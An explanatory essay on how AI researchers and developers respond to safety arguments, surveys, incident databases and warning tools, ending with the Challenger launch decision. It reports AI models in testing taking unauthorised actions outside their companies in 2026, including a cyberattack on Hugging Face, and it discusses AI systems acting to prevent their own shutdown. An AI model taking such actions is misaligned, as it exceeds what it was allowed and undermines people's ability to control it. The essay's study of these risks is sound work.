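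Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side. His impression, not based on a survey, was that the median machine-learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for Philosophy. He came to believe that researchers underrate it, and he argued this from evidence that engineers accept. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as developers made them larger. Similar changes occur in other sciences. For example, a large enough lump of plutonium starts a chain reaction, though a small one is fairly stable. Someone who takes the history of the field seriously should therefore expect future systems to fail in ways that no current system does, and thought experiments are one of the few ways to look for such failures in advance.

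He also thinks philosophers undervalue data. In his view, well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. He finds neither approach satisfactory, and believes nobody has a single good method for thinking about the risks of future systems.

One reader of *More is different for AI* objected that people worried about existential risk treat every safety problem as a possible machine-learning paper, instead of taking a broad engineering approach that draws on many disciplines. The objection is fair, since safety margins, access limits and reports of near misses all come from engineering and don't require a better training method. A warning that interests a researcher because it poses a new puzzle may be of little use to an engineer who runs a database.

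### What conference authors liked

In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers about safety. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of them thought the subject was important and planned to work on it or had already tried, while others felt unqualified. The same analysis cites Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student who had discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics. He advised explaining rather than trying to convince, taking criticism seriously, and sending researchers papers that their own field had already accepted.

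Gates and Collin Burns then ran a small pilot study to find out which introductions to AI safety researchers preferred. They chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of these authors read or watched eight items. The authors scored each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The items came out roughly in this order:

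| Item | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how AI changes with scale | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates's talk on what AI researchers think | 2nd | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman's essay on why language researchers should engage with safety | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | 3rd |
| John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
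| Stuart Russell's 2014 essay on the dangers of advanced AI | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research | joint 6th | not ranked | joint 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard | joint 6th | joint 6th | joint 4th |
| Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8th | joint 6th | 8th |

In their written comments, the authors repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers, and for empirical evidence and realism instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Some people in AI safety make similar criticisms of their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said that it relied too much on theoretical arguments, or put people off by pushing weird or extreme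 views. But the experts didn't agree on any one mistake, and none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that many of them criticised.

The ranking is weak evidence. If the scores for an item typically varied by about 1.5 points, the average of 28 scores would have a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points, so many of the gaps between items could be due to chance. Everyone also went through the items in the same order. Someone who starts with an essay she finds far-fetched may be less patient with the next one, and this effect can't be measured because the order never varied. The participants had been in touch with Gates, who ran the study and gave the talk that came second, though they criticised items freely in their comments.

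More fundamentally, the scores don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Several readers of the results objected that the favourites may have done well because they said less about existential risk. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, while the two lowest-scoring items argue directly that AI could be catastrophic. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a research field and hear the basic argument for worrying. But Gates's talk came second even though it discusses alignment and existential risk throughout, which is some evidence against the objection. Its coverage of what other machine-learning researchers think, including their counterarguments, may have helped.

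Another reader replied that it can be useful to get researchers thinking about the subject, because a year later they may be more receptive to the full argument or reach it by themselves. This alarmed a third reader, who thought people should choose arguments because they are true, not because they persuade. Starting from points an audience already accepts is honest as long as the speaker eventually states her conclusion and gives listeners a fair chance to reject it. If she never states it, they may not learn why she is worried.

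Researchers found Cotra's essay about as informative as the pieces by Schulman and Russell, but agreed with it less. This matters to anyone who cares more about accuracy than popularity, because choosing essays by popularity would exclude one like this, even though researchers can learn from something they disagree with.

### Four passages and no clear effect

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether a short reading changes experts' beliefs. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and one in six worked in industry. They said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read one of four passages, which a computer assigned at random, and answered again:

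- Russell's essay, which had also been in the pilot study
- a passage from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a warning that is largely about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk.

Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. They were slightly more worried on average after reading, but no passage produced a statistically significant change, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Field concludes that arguments with an expert behind them did somewhat better than alarming scenarios. This is true of how readers received the passages, but he has no evidence that Russell's passage changed more minds.

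Russell's reputation may also have helped. To find out, someone would have to give researchers the same passage under different names.

Some participants had the same complaints as the authors in the pilot. One wrote that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because the same reasoning, applied to computer chips, would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

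Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews that a reading doesn't shift. That may be true, but his experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people reached the questions after the passage, or about 22 per passage. If the changes in people's answers typically varied by about a point, groups of that size could reliably reveal only a difference of at least 0.8 points on the five-point scale. A reading that takes less than five minutes would rarely have so large an effect. The result therefore rules out a large effect, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

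### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field also found that people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He calls this the "controllable tool" view. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view. People with the "controllable tool" view generally wanted advanced AI sooner.

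The probability of extinction will sound absurd as an opening point to a listener who takes the tool view, because she assumes that an operator could switch the system off. She would first need to hear why a system might act to prevent a shutdown, or about a case in which one did.

But the two groups overlap. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that the people warning about it most loudly exaggerate it. A speaker who treats such a person as an opponent will probably lose their support.

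On average, industry respondents agreed more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27, where 5 is strong agreement), but agreed less that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). The industry group was small, so these differences may not appear in a larger sample. If they do, someone asking engineers to support a safety measure may not need to persuade them that a catastrophe is likely.

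### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field thinks some experts may be sceptical mainly because they don't know the safety literature. He asked experts how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system would have reason to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever its final goal was. 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, so the paper's abstract is wrong to state that only 21% had.

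The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with terms such as "scalable oversight". Of those who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that better explanations of the basic concepts could reduce scepticism.

The same pattern would appear if people already worried about AI sought out the literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one AI safety fellowship, which had also supported Field's study. They made up about 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people, and nearly all of them strongly disagreed that we can always turn AIs off. They had probably applied for the fellowship because they were worried, and they very likely knew the vocabulary.

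A group this small can change the result considerably. About 26 of the 111 experts knew "scalable oversight" fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then four of the remaining 16 did, or 25%. That is still lower than 41%, but with only 16 people the difference could easily be due to chance.

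People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the experts, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although 63% had barely heard of "instrumental convergence". At least 14% must therefore have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Similarly, 43% barely knew "empirical risk minimization", a standard concept in machine-learning theory, but that doesn't mean they couldn't judge whether a system works. Field also relied on the experts to rate their own knowledge, which people tend to do badly.

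Other surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys* found that, in AI Impacts' 2022 data, researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were also more likely to see an existential risk and to want more safety research. Thinking about the subject may have worried them, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. The link was absent from the median estimates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

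Only the reading experiment in Field's study can separate the two explanations, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It does not support his theory, though reading a single passage is much less than knowing a literature. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimate of the risk, while no self-described expert did. Perhaps the experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. That would fit the theory for people new to the subject, but it would also mean that repeating the arguments to specialists does little.

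A better test would offer a course of several weeks to researchers who hadn't sought one out, and randomly assign half to take it a year later. If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, the first group should be more worried than the second by the time the second starts. The organisers should also test whether participants can explain the arguments on both sides, since a course can make people more worried without helping them understand anything.

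### Laboratories and universities

Where researchers work may affect what they know and how worried they are. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that could do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Twenty researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

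All those who worked at the leading AI companies said that they regularly discussed the subject with colleagues, often with encouragement from senior leaders. Academics had thought about it less. One doctoral student said that people who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher explained that people inside the companies remember earlier arguments that progress would stop, and saw them proved wrong. Others pointed out that believers often leave universities to join the companies, and that the companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they need to impress investors.

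These accounts make both simple explanations look incomplete. The companies attract people who already expect rapid progress, then give them early access to new models and surround them with colleagues who talk about that progress. A reading list can't reproduce any of this for academics, though showing them what the models can do might be more persuasive.

Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. In eight interviews, researchers mentioned progress in coding, including the length of task that an AI system can complete by itself. The non-profit METR measures this length by how long the task takes a skilled person. One company researcher said that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". In five interviews, people named a first success at something like discovering a new algorithm, training a model without help, or winning a mathematics competition,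 even if the system couldn't do it reliably. All of these are observable, and sceptics and believers can agree in advance on what would count.

However, people may not change their minds when the evidence arrives. An OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same summer, and anyone who had named this as a milestone could later decide that it mattered less than they had thought. A speaker can make it harder to move the milestone by asking a sceptical colleague to write down beforehand what result would worry her, and by committing to a result that would reassure the speaker.

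Measurable evidence, like the cleaning robot, can fail to represent the larger danger. When the interviewers asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response if an AI system crosses them, a forecasting researcher replied: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it was meant to capture. A test score is easy to check, but a system could exceed the limit harmlessly or become dangerous without reaching it. Communicators who offer engineers a measurement should therefore explain why it is a sign of the larger risk.

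The 25 interviewees aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, so their answers don't show that 80% of researchers share this concern. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts, including some made at a training programme for safety researchers.

### What researchers say worries them most

A much larger survey gives a different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 4% named alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*,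 adds that the share naming existential risk was 3% in both universities and industry.

AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, have produced median estimates of 5% or 10% for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. The surveys reached different people, but their results could be compatible. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud because she sees it happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability, as AI Impacts does, hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are and leaves no room for other ways of describing the problem. Their own question lets people use their own words, but the 3% leaves out anyone whose second-greatest worry is extinction.

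Their answers help a speaker decide where to start. Researchers already worry about people using AI to do harm, so she could begin with an agent that helps a criminal break into a network, then ask what would happen if the agent did the same thing without being told to. She should also expect some suspicion, because more researchers named hype (5%) than existential risk as their main worry. If she exaggerates what the system can do, they may dismiss her claims as more hype.

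### After the incidents of summer 2026

All these surveys came before the summer of 2026, when models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unauthorised actions outside the companies, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents had "spooked the industry", including many researchers inside the laboratories. If that is right, the incidents may have been more convincing than any essay, since they were recent events involving real systems, which the authors in the pilot study had asked for. But a journalist's impression can't show how many people changed their minds or by how much.

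At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It called for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported over 1,200 signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by September Fortune counted more than 1,300.

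The number of signatories is impressive, but people chose whether to sign, and many who disagreed presumably ignored the letter. Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed it, which would have made it easier for their staff to sign. It is also unclear whether the incidents persuaded the signatories, because the letter is about automated AI development, the same risk that 20 of the 25 researchers had named a year earlier. The signatories ask only for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, so an engineer could sign while thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

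## Do incident records and warnings in software tools help developers see hazards?

Many AI products come from people who do no AI research. They write a prompt, which is a set of instructions for an existing language model, and connect the model to a company's systems. Before finishing *Farsight*, a warning tool for such developers, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about possible harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One engineer avoided compliance checklists unless they were compulsory.

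### How a failure gets into the database

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that AI companies kept making the same mistakes because, unlike the aviation industry, they had no shared record of past failures. He introduced the AI Incident Database to supply one. It covers cases in which an AI system in real use caused harm or nearly did. An entry goes through four steps:

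1. Someone finds an account of an AI failure, usually in the news, and submits a link or a fuller report.
2. The submission waits in a queue until an editor reviews it.
3. The editor adds it to an existing incident or opens a new one, with a description and links to the coverage.
4. Developers, researchers and teachers can then search the text or filter the entries.

By 2024 the AI Incident Database had more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Reports often cover the same incident, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counted 874 separate incidents in January 2025. New incidents can also take time to appear. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) found that most full reports in the queue had been there for a week or two,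 but many bare links had been there for over a year. So if a developer finds no incident like the one she fears, it may still have happened.

### What changed in the classroom

Feffer and colleagues tried out the database in an 80-minute class, the first of a graduate course on AI and society. Most of the students had a technical background, and 73% had no training in AI ethics. Each student read summaries of ten incidents and picked one to study. They noted what had gone wrong, who was partly responsible, who could have been harmed and what anyone had done about it. Then they formed teams of four, looked for a recent incident that the database lacked, and submitted it.

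Two-thirds of the students said afterwards that they were more motivated to take the course, and nobody said they were less motivated. Thirty students also said, before and after the class, which value was most urgent for the responsible use of machine learning:

| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
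| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the thirty students changed their answer, but the overall shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). If the class had no effect, a shift at least this large would still happen by chance about one time in five. The study had no control group, and the students had discussed the incidents with each other and with the teaching staff running the study. Five of the six who chose accountability afterwards already had training in AI ethics, so the incidents may have reminded them of ideas they had met before.

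Feffer and colleagues suspect that students' concerns shifted towards safety because the database contains so many stories about events like car crashes. If so, the mix of stories affected what the students thought was urgent, whether or not that mix matched the failures that actually occur.

This study measured only the students' awareness, not whether they could find a hazard in an unfamiliar system. Most of them were no clearer afterward about what engineers should do differently.

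### A past incident compared with an analogy

A developer who learns from an AI incident is reasoning by analogy, but the incident usually resembles her product more closely than a contractor or a gorilla does, since it also involves AI. She still has to apply Hesse's test by checking whether the cause of the failure is also present in her product.

Shared wording is a poor guide to which past incidents are relevant to a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a search for incidents relevant to a digital wallet that stores receipts. A method that compared the wording of descriptions returned a dispute about the images Adobe used to train a picture generator. The paper's own method returned a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The second incident is much more useful to the wallet's developer because a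 wallet, like a chatbot, holds private data that a fault could show to the wrong person.

The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of how often failures happen, since the database includes only failures that someone noticed, reported and submitted. Suppose company chatbots give 10,000 customers wrong information about refunds, and journalists cover one case in 1,000. Criminals use chatbots in 20 frauds, and journalists cover half of them. The database would contain ten cases of each, though wrong refund information is 500 times as common. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then on record, and inferred that fewer than 10% of AI incidents are malicious "if these examples are representative". They probably aren't, because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was certain to attract coverage, while an agent that loses a small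 shop's orders may attract none.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, has the same limit. It catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI took some action, and 81 of these (24%) involved actual harm. The registry doesn't count the agents that worked normally, so it can't show what share of agents cause harm.

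The registry is more useful for finding gaps in a company's tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. An attacker triggers the failure in every InjecAgent case, but the registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent could miss this kind of failure.

### Farsight, step by step

A developer has to remember to search a database, and most of those whom Wang and colleagues interviewed weren't thinking about harm in the first place. Farsight therefore appears inside the program in which they write prompts:

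1. The developer runs her prompt. Farsight turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database.
2. A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports are similar, and becomes more eye-catching as the alert level rises.
3. If she clicks on it, a sidebar lists up to 30 related headlines. A language model also suggests how people might use the product and gives a possible harm for each use. It sorts the uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse.
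4. Another click opens a tree that branches from the product to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. She can delete suggestions, add her own and rate how severe each harm would be.

For a prompt that gives feedback on school essays, Farsight might suggest that teachers will use it for marking and that students will feel they aren't getting personal feedback.

The alert symbol shows how closely a product resembles past news stories, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for risk. It may therefore flag a harmless product in a heavily reported field and miss a dangerous product of a new kind because no past story resembles it.

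### Longer lists of harms

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each of three tools: Farsight, a lighter version without the tree, and a document that combined guidance from Microsoft with a list of harm types. Each person first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help, then used their assigned tool to think about software that detects abusive text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

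After using Farsight, people working unaided listed an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at the start. The increase was 3.00 for the lighter version, while people who used the document listed 0.14 fewer. People also listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight open than with the document. That figure is less impressive because it includes harms that the language model wrote and participants only accepted.

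Seven raters then judged how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which tool each person had used. Their ratings showed no significant change in either, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Farsight led people to list more harms, but the ratings are too noisy to show whether it improved the lists.

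People also changed how they looked for harms. Most had started with technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started with who would use the product and for what. This might correct a common blind spot, since *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that the risks developers report are mainly technical, and that fewer than 2% concern people relying on AI too much or losing control over their own decisions.

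Participants rated the panel of past incidents lower than Farsight's other features. Some said the incidents weren't very relevant, or the articles took too long to read. Both versions of Farsight showed incidents alongside generated harms, so the study can't show how much the incidents contributed. The study also tested participants only once, straight after they used the tool, and the effect may fade.

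### Fictional stories and better-matched incidents

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach developers who don't care about responsible AI (RAI). At an organisation they observed, a data scientist told them there were "no responsible AI concerns for this project". Another team filled in its risk forms only after the work, to show clients that it had complied.

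Their tool uses a language model to write "sticky stories", fictional accounts of harm done by the developer's own product. In one, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift's only user, a disabled employee, is trapped in it for hours. The tool generates stories about many kinds of people and harm, rewrites them to be more surprising, and selects the two most severe.

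In the experiment, 29 practitioners listed harms from their own projects. They did this first without any stories and then, for a different type of harm, with either two sticky stories or two plain ones of similar length:

| Group | Time on task, first to second | Harms listed, first to second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 to 8.3 minutes | 1.46 to 1.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 to 16.6 minutes | 1.31 to 2.31 |

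Nahar and colleagues describe the increase in time spent as tenfold, which seems to refer to the change from the first task to the second. Readers of sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as readers of plain ones, which is still a large effect for two short stories.

The tool picks stories that are severe and surprising, and surprising failures are usually rare. A developer who reads about the lift may sensibly check how her software treats equipment that few people use, but she may also overestimate how common such cases are. The researchers measured how long people worked and what harms they listed, but not whether they got better at judging how likely harms were.

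Tang and colleagues instead tried to find real incidents that fit a product better. Their system, RiskLens, compares a product with 2,034 incidents on wording and on eight features, such as the type of technology and who uses it. The language model GPT-4o judged RiskLens's choices better than those of a wording-only method in 86% of 246 comparisons. However, GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train RiskLens, so the result partly reflects how consistent GPT-4o's judgments are. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which gives the result some support.

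Twenty-one people, including graduate students and researchers, then planned a risk assessment, used RiskLens and revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all eleven qualities, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from RiskLens and how much from having a second attempt, and being more confident in a plan doesn't make it more accurate.

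### Three warnings for one customer-service agent

Suppose a developer is building an agent for an online shop. It answers questions about returns and can issue refunds of up to $200.

A generic warning that AI can make mistakes adds almost nothing, because she knows this already and the warning doesn't suggest what to do.

A checklist might include questions about what the agent can do without approval, whose data it can read and who can switch it off. It covers hazards that no single story would, and might lead the developer to notice that the agent can see every customer's address. But she can also tick every box in a minute without thinking, as Nahar and colleagues saw some staff do.

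For the incident, she reads about Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. This was against the airline's policy, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. She learns from the case that a company may have to pay when a customer relies on a policy its chatbot made up. Her own agent could do more damage because it can issue the money itself.

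She can also use the incident to design a test, in which she asks the agent 200 questions about returns and compares the answers with the shop's policy. If three are wrong, she would estimate an error rate of 1.5%, or 150 wrong answers a month if customers ask 10,000 such questions a month. With 200 trials, the true figure could plausibly be from about 30 to 430. She could not have got even this rough estimate from the Air Canada case. She would do best to use the checklist to look for hazards, the incident to understand one of them, and the test to estimate how often it happens.

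### Warning fatigue

Software developers already get many automatic warnings, mostly about security. *The potential of LLM-generated reports in DevSecOps* (Lykousas, Argyropoulos and Casino, 2024) describes alert fatigue, in which people get so many warnings that they become less responsive to all of them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a study of 30 open-source projects in which developers never dealt with 56% of the security warnings. They were more likely to dismiss warnings from tools whose descriptions were complicated or hard to act on.

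Fatigue is only one possible reason. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) points out that some developers may never have seen the warnings, particularly if they don't use the tool that produces them. Others misread the warnings or can't tell how serious they are, according to earlier research that *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes.

False alarms make the problem worse when real hazards are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A tool that flags 90% of the dangerous prompts and 10% of the rest will produce 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 16% of its alerts will be correct. A stricter tool that flags 70% of the dangerous prompts and 1% of the rest will produce 14 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. Developers are more likely to take the second tool seriously, but it misses six dangerous prompts instead of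 two. In a survey at Microsoft, also described in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, developers were willing to miss more real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. That is reasonable for minor bugs, but less so if one missed prompt could let an agent wipe a customer database.

Wang and colleagues tried to limit fatigue by making Farsight's symbol conspicuous only when many reports match. Their sessions lasted 90 minutes at most, so they couldn't tell whether people would start to ignore it after a month. Some participants already felt anxious because Farsight had shown them harms but no way to prevent them. One suggested that people have an "empathy quota", and that such warnings could use it up and leave less for more useful work.

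Warnings that explain the consequences may help. Lykousas and colleagues had a language model write security reports that stressed the harm a problem could cause if nobody fixed it. Developers said in a survey that these reports would make them more likely to act at once, but the researchers didn't observe what the developers did.

### From awareness to a safer product

None of the four studies of students and developers compared finished products. Feffer and colleagues recorded opinions, Wang and colleagues counted and rated harms, and Tang and colleagues had people rate their own plans. Nahar and colleagues asked participants two months later whether they had changed anything in their projects, but they relied on what people reported and say they can't establish long-term effects. In the Farsight study, some people talked about adding a human review or an appeals process, and one said they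 would reconsider whether the feature was worth building, but nobody checked whether any of this happened.

Also, ignorance of past failures may not be the main obstacle. Feffer and colleagues blame repeated failures largely on developers not knowing about earlier ones. For example, they cite Google's software, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's, which labelled Black men as primates in 2021. But the Google case was reported worldwide, and many of Meta's engineers had probably heard of it. An engineer who knows about a failure may still lack the time to test for it or the authority to delay a release.

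According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, developers paid much more attention to warnings in projects that had a dedicated security engineer or a team member who championed security. Those teams may have cared more about security from the start. Even so, a warning seems more likely to lead to a fix when handling it is part of someone's job.

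## What makes companies act on a warning?

In January 1986, engineers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Looking for this kind of problem was part of their job. Their managers backed them at first but changed their minds the same evening. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident questioned people on both sides of the argument, so we know far more than usual about how the company handled the warning.

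### The night before the launch

Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber-like O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. After a January 1985 flight that followed a very cold spell, engineers found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, suspected that cold had made the rings too stiff to seal in time. He told the Commission that using a cold ring was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

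This analogy explains the mechanism well, because a brick and a cold ring are both too stiff to fill a gap. But it doesn't give the temperature at which a ring becomes too stiff, and NASA's managers wanted evidence for a particular limit.

For the morning of 28 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The evening before went roughly as follows:

1. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers presented their charts to NASA managers by telephone. Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.
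2. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.
3. At about 10:30, Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
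4. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11:00, Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching.

Stanley Reinartz, who managed NASA's shuttle projects office, chose not to take Thiokol's objections to his superiors. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't known about the objections.

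### What the charts left out

The engineers' evidence about temperature came mainly from two flights. On the one at 53°F, a lot of gas had got past the rings and left jet-black soot, while on the one at 75°F, less had got past and the soot was grey. NASA's managers could reply that the problem had occurred on both a cold day and a warm one, so temperature didn't explain it.

That reply seems reasonable as long as one looks only at flights with damaged rings. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage:

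| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300 (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21). This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

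The Commission also concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F, but four flights are too few to establish that. If the true rate of damage were 50%, all four flights would still have damage one time in 16. All four shuttles had also landed safely, so the data couldn't give the chance of a disaster at 26°F. The data did show that the risk was probably rising as the temperature fell, and that this launch would be much colder than any before it.

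Incident databases, which leave out the AI systems that worked, have the same gap as the managers' comparison.

### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

In his book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. He thought the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. Their 13 charts left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier launches, and none plotted temperature against damage for every flight. Tufte drew a graph that did, and argued that if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* makes the stronger claim that the graph would have removed all doubt from the managers' minds and saved the crew.

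Boisjoly helped to write a reply. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) make three main objections:

- The engineers didn't have the data. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two of the flights. Boisjoly had listed launch temperatures among the information he needed in September 1985, and he received none of it.
- Tufte graphed the wrong effect. He scored overall damage, which includes erosion of the rings, while the engineers were afraid that a cold ring wouldn't seal at all and would let gas burn through the side of the rocket.
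- He mixed two kinds of temperature. On the cold-weather flight of January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the engineers calculated that the rings were still at 53°F.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the first objection is strong, because nobody can fairly blame an engineer for leaving out figures he asked for and never got. The objection doesn't clear NASA or Thiokol, though. The Commission found that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither organisation had done one.

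The engineers' other evidence was mixed. Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But the joints had sealed in four test firings on the ground, with the rings at 47°F to 50°F. Managers could therefore cite test results in favor of either launching or waiting.

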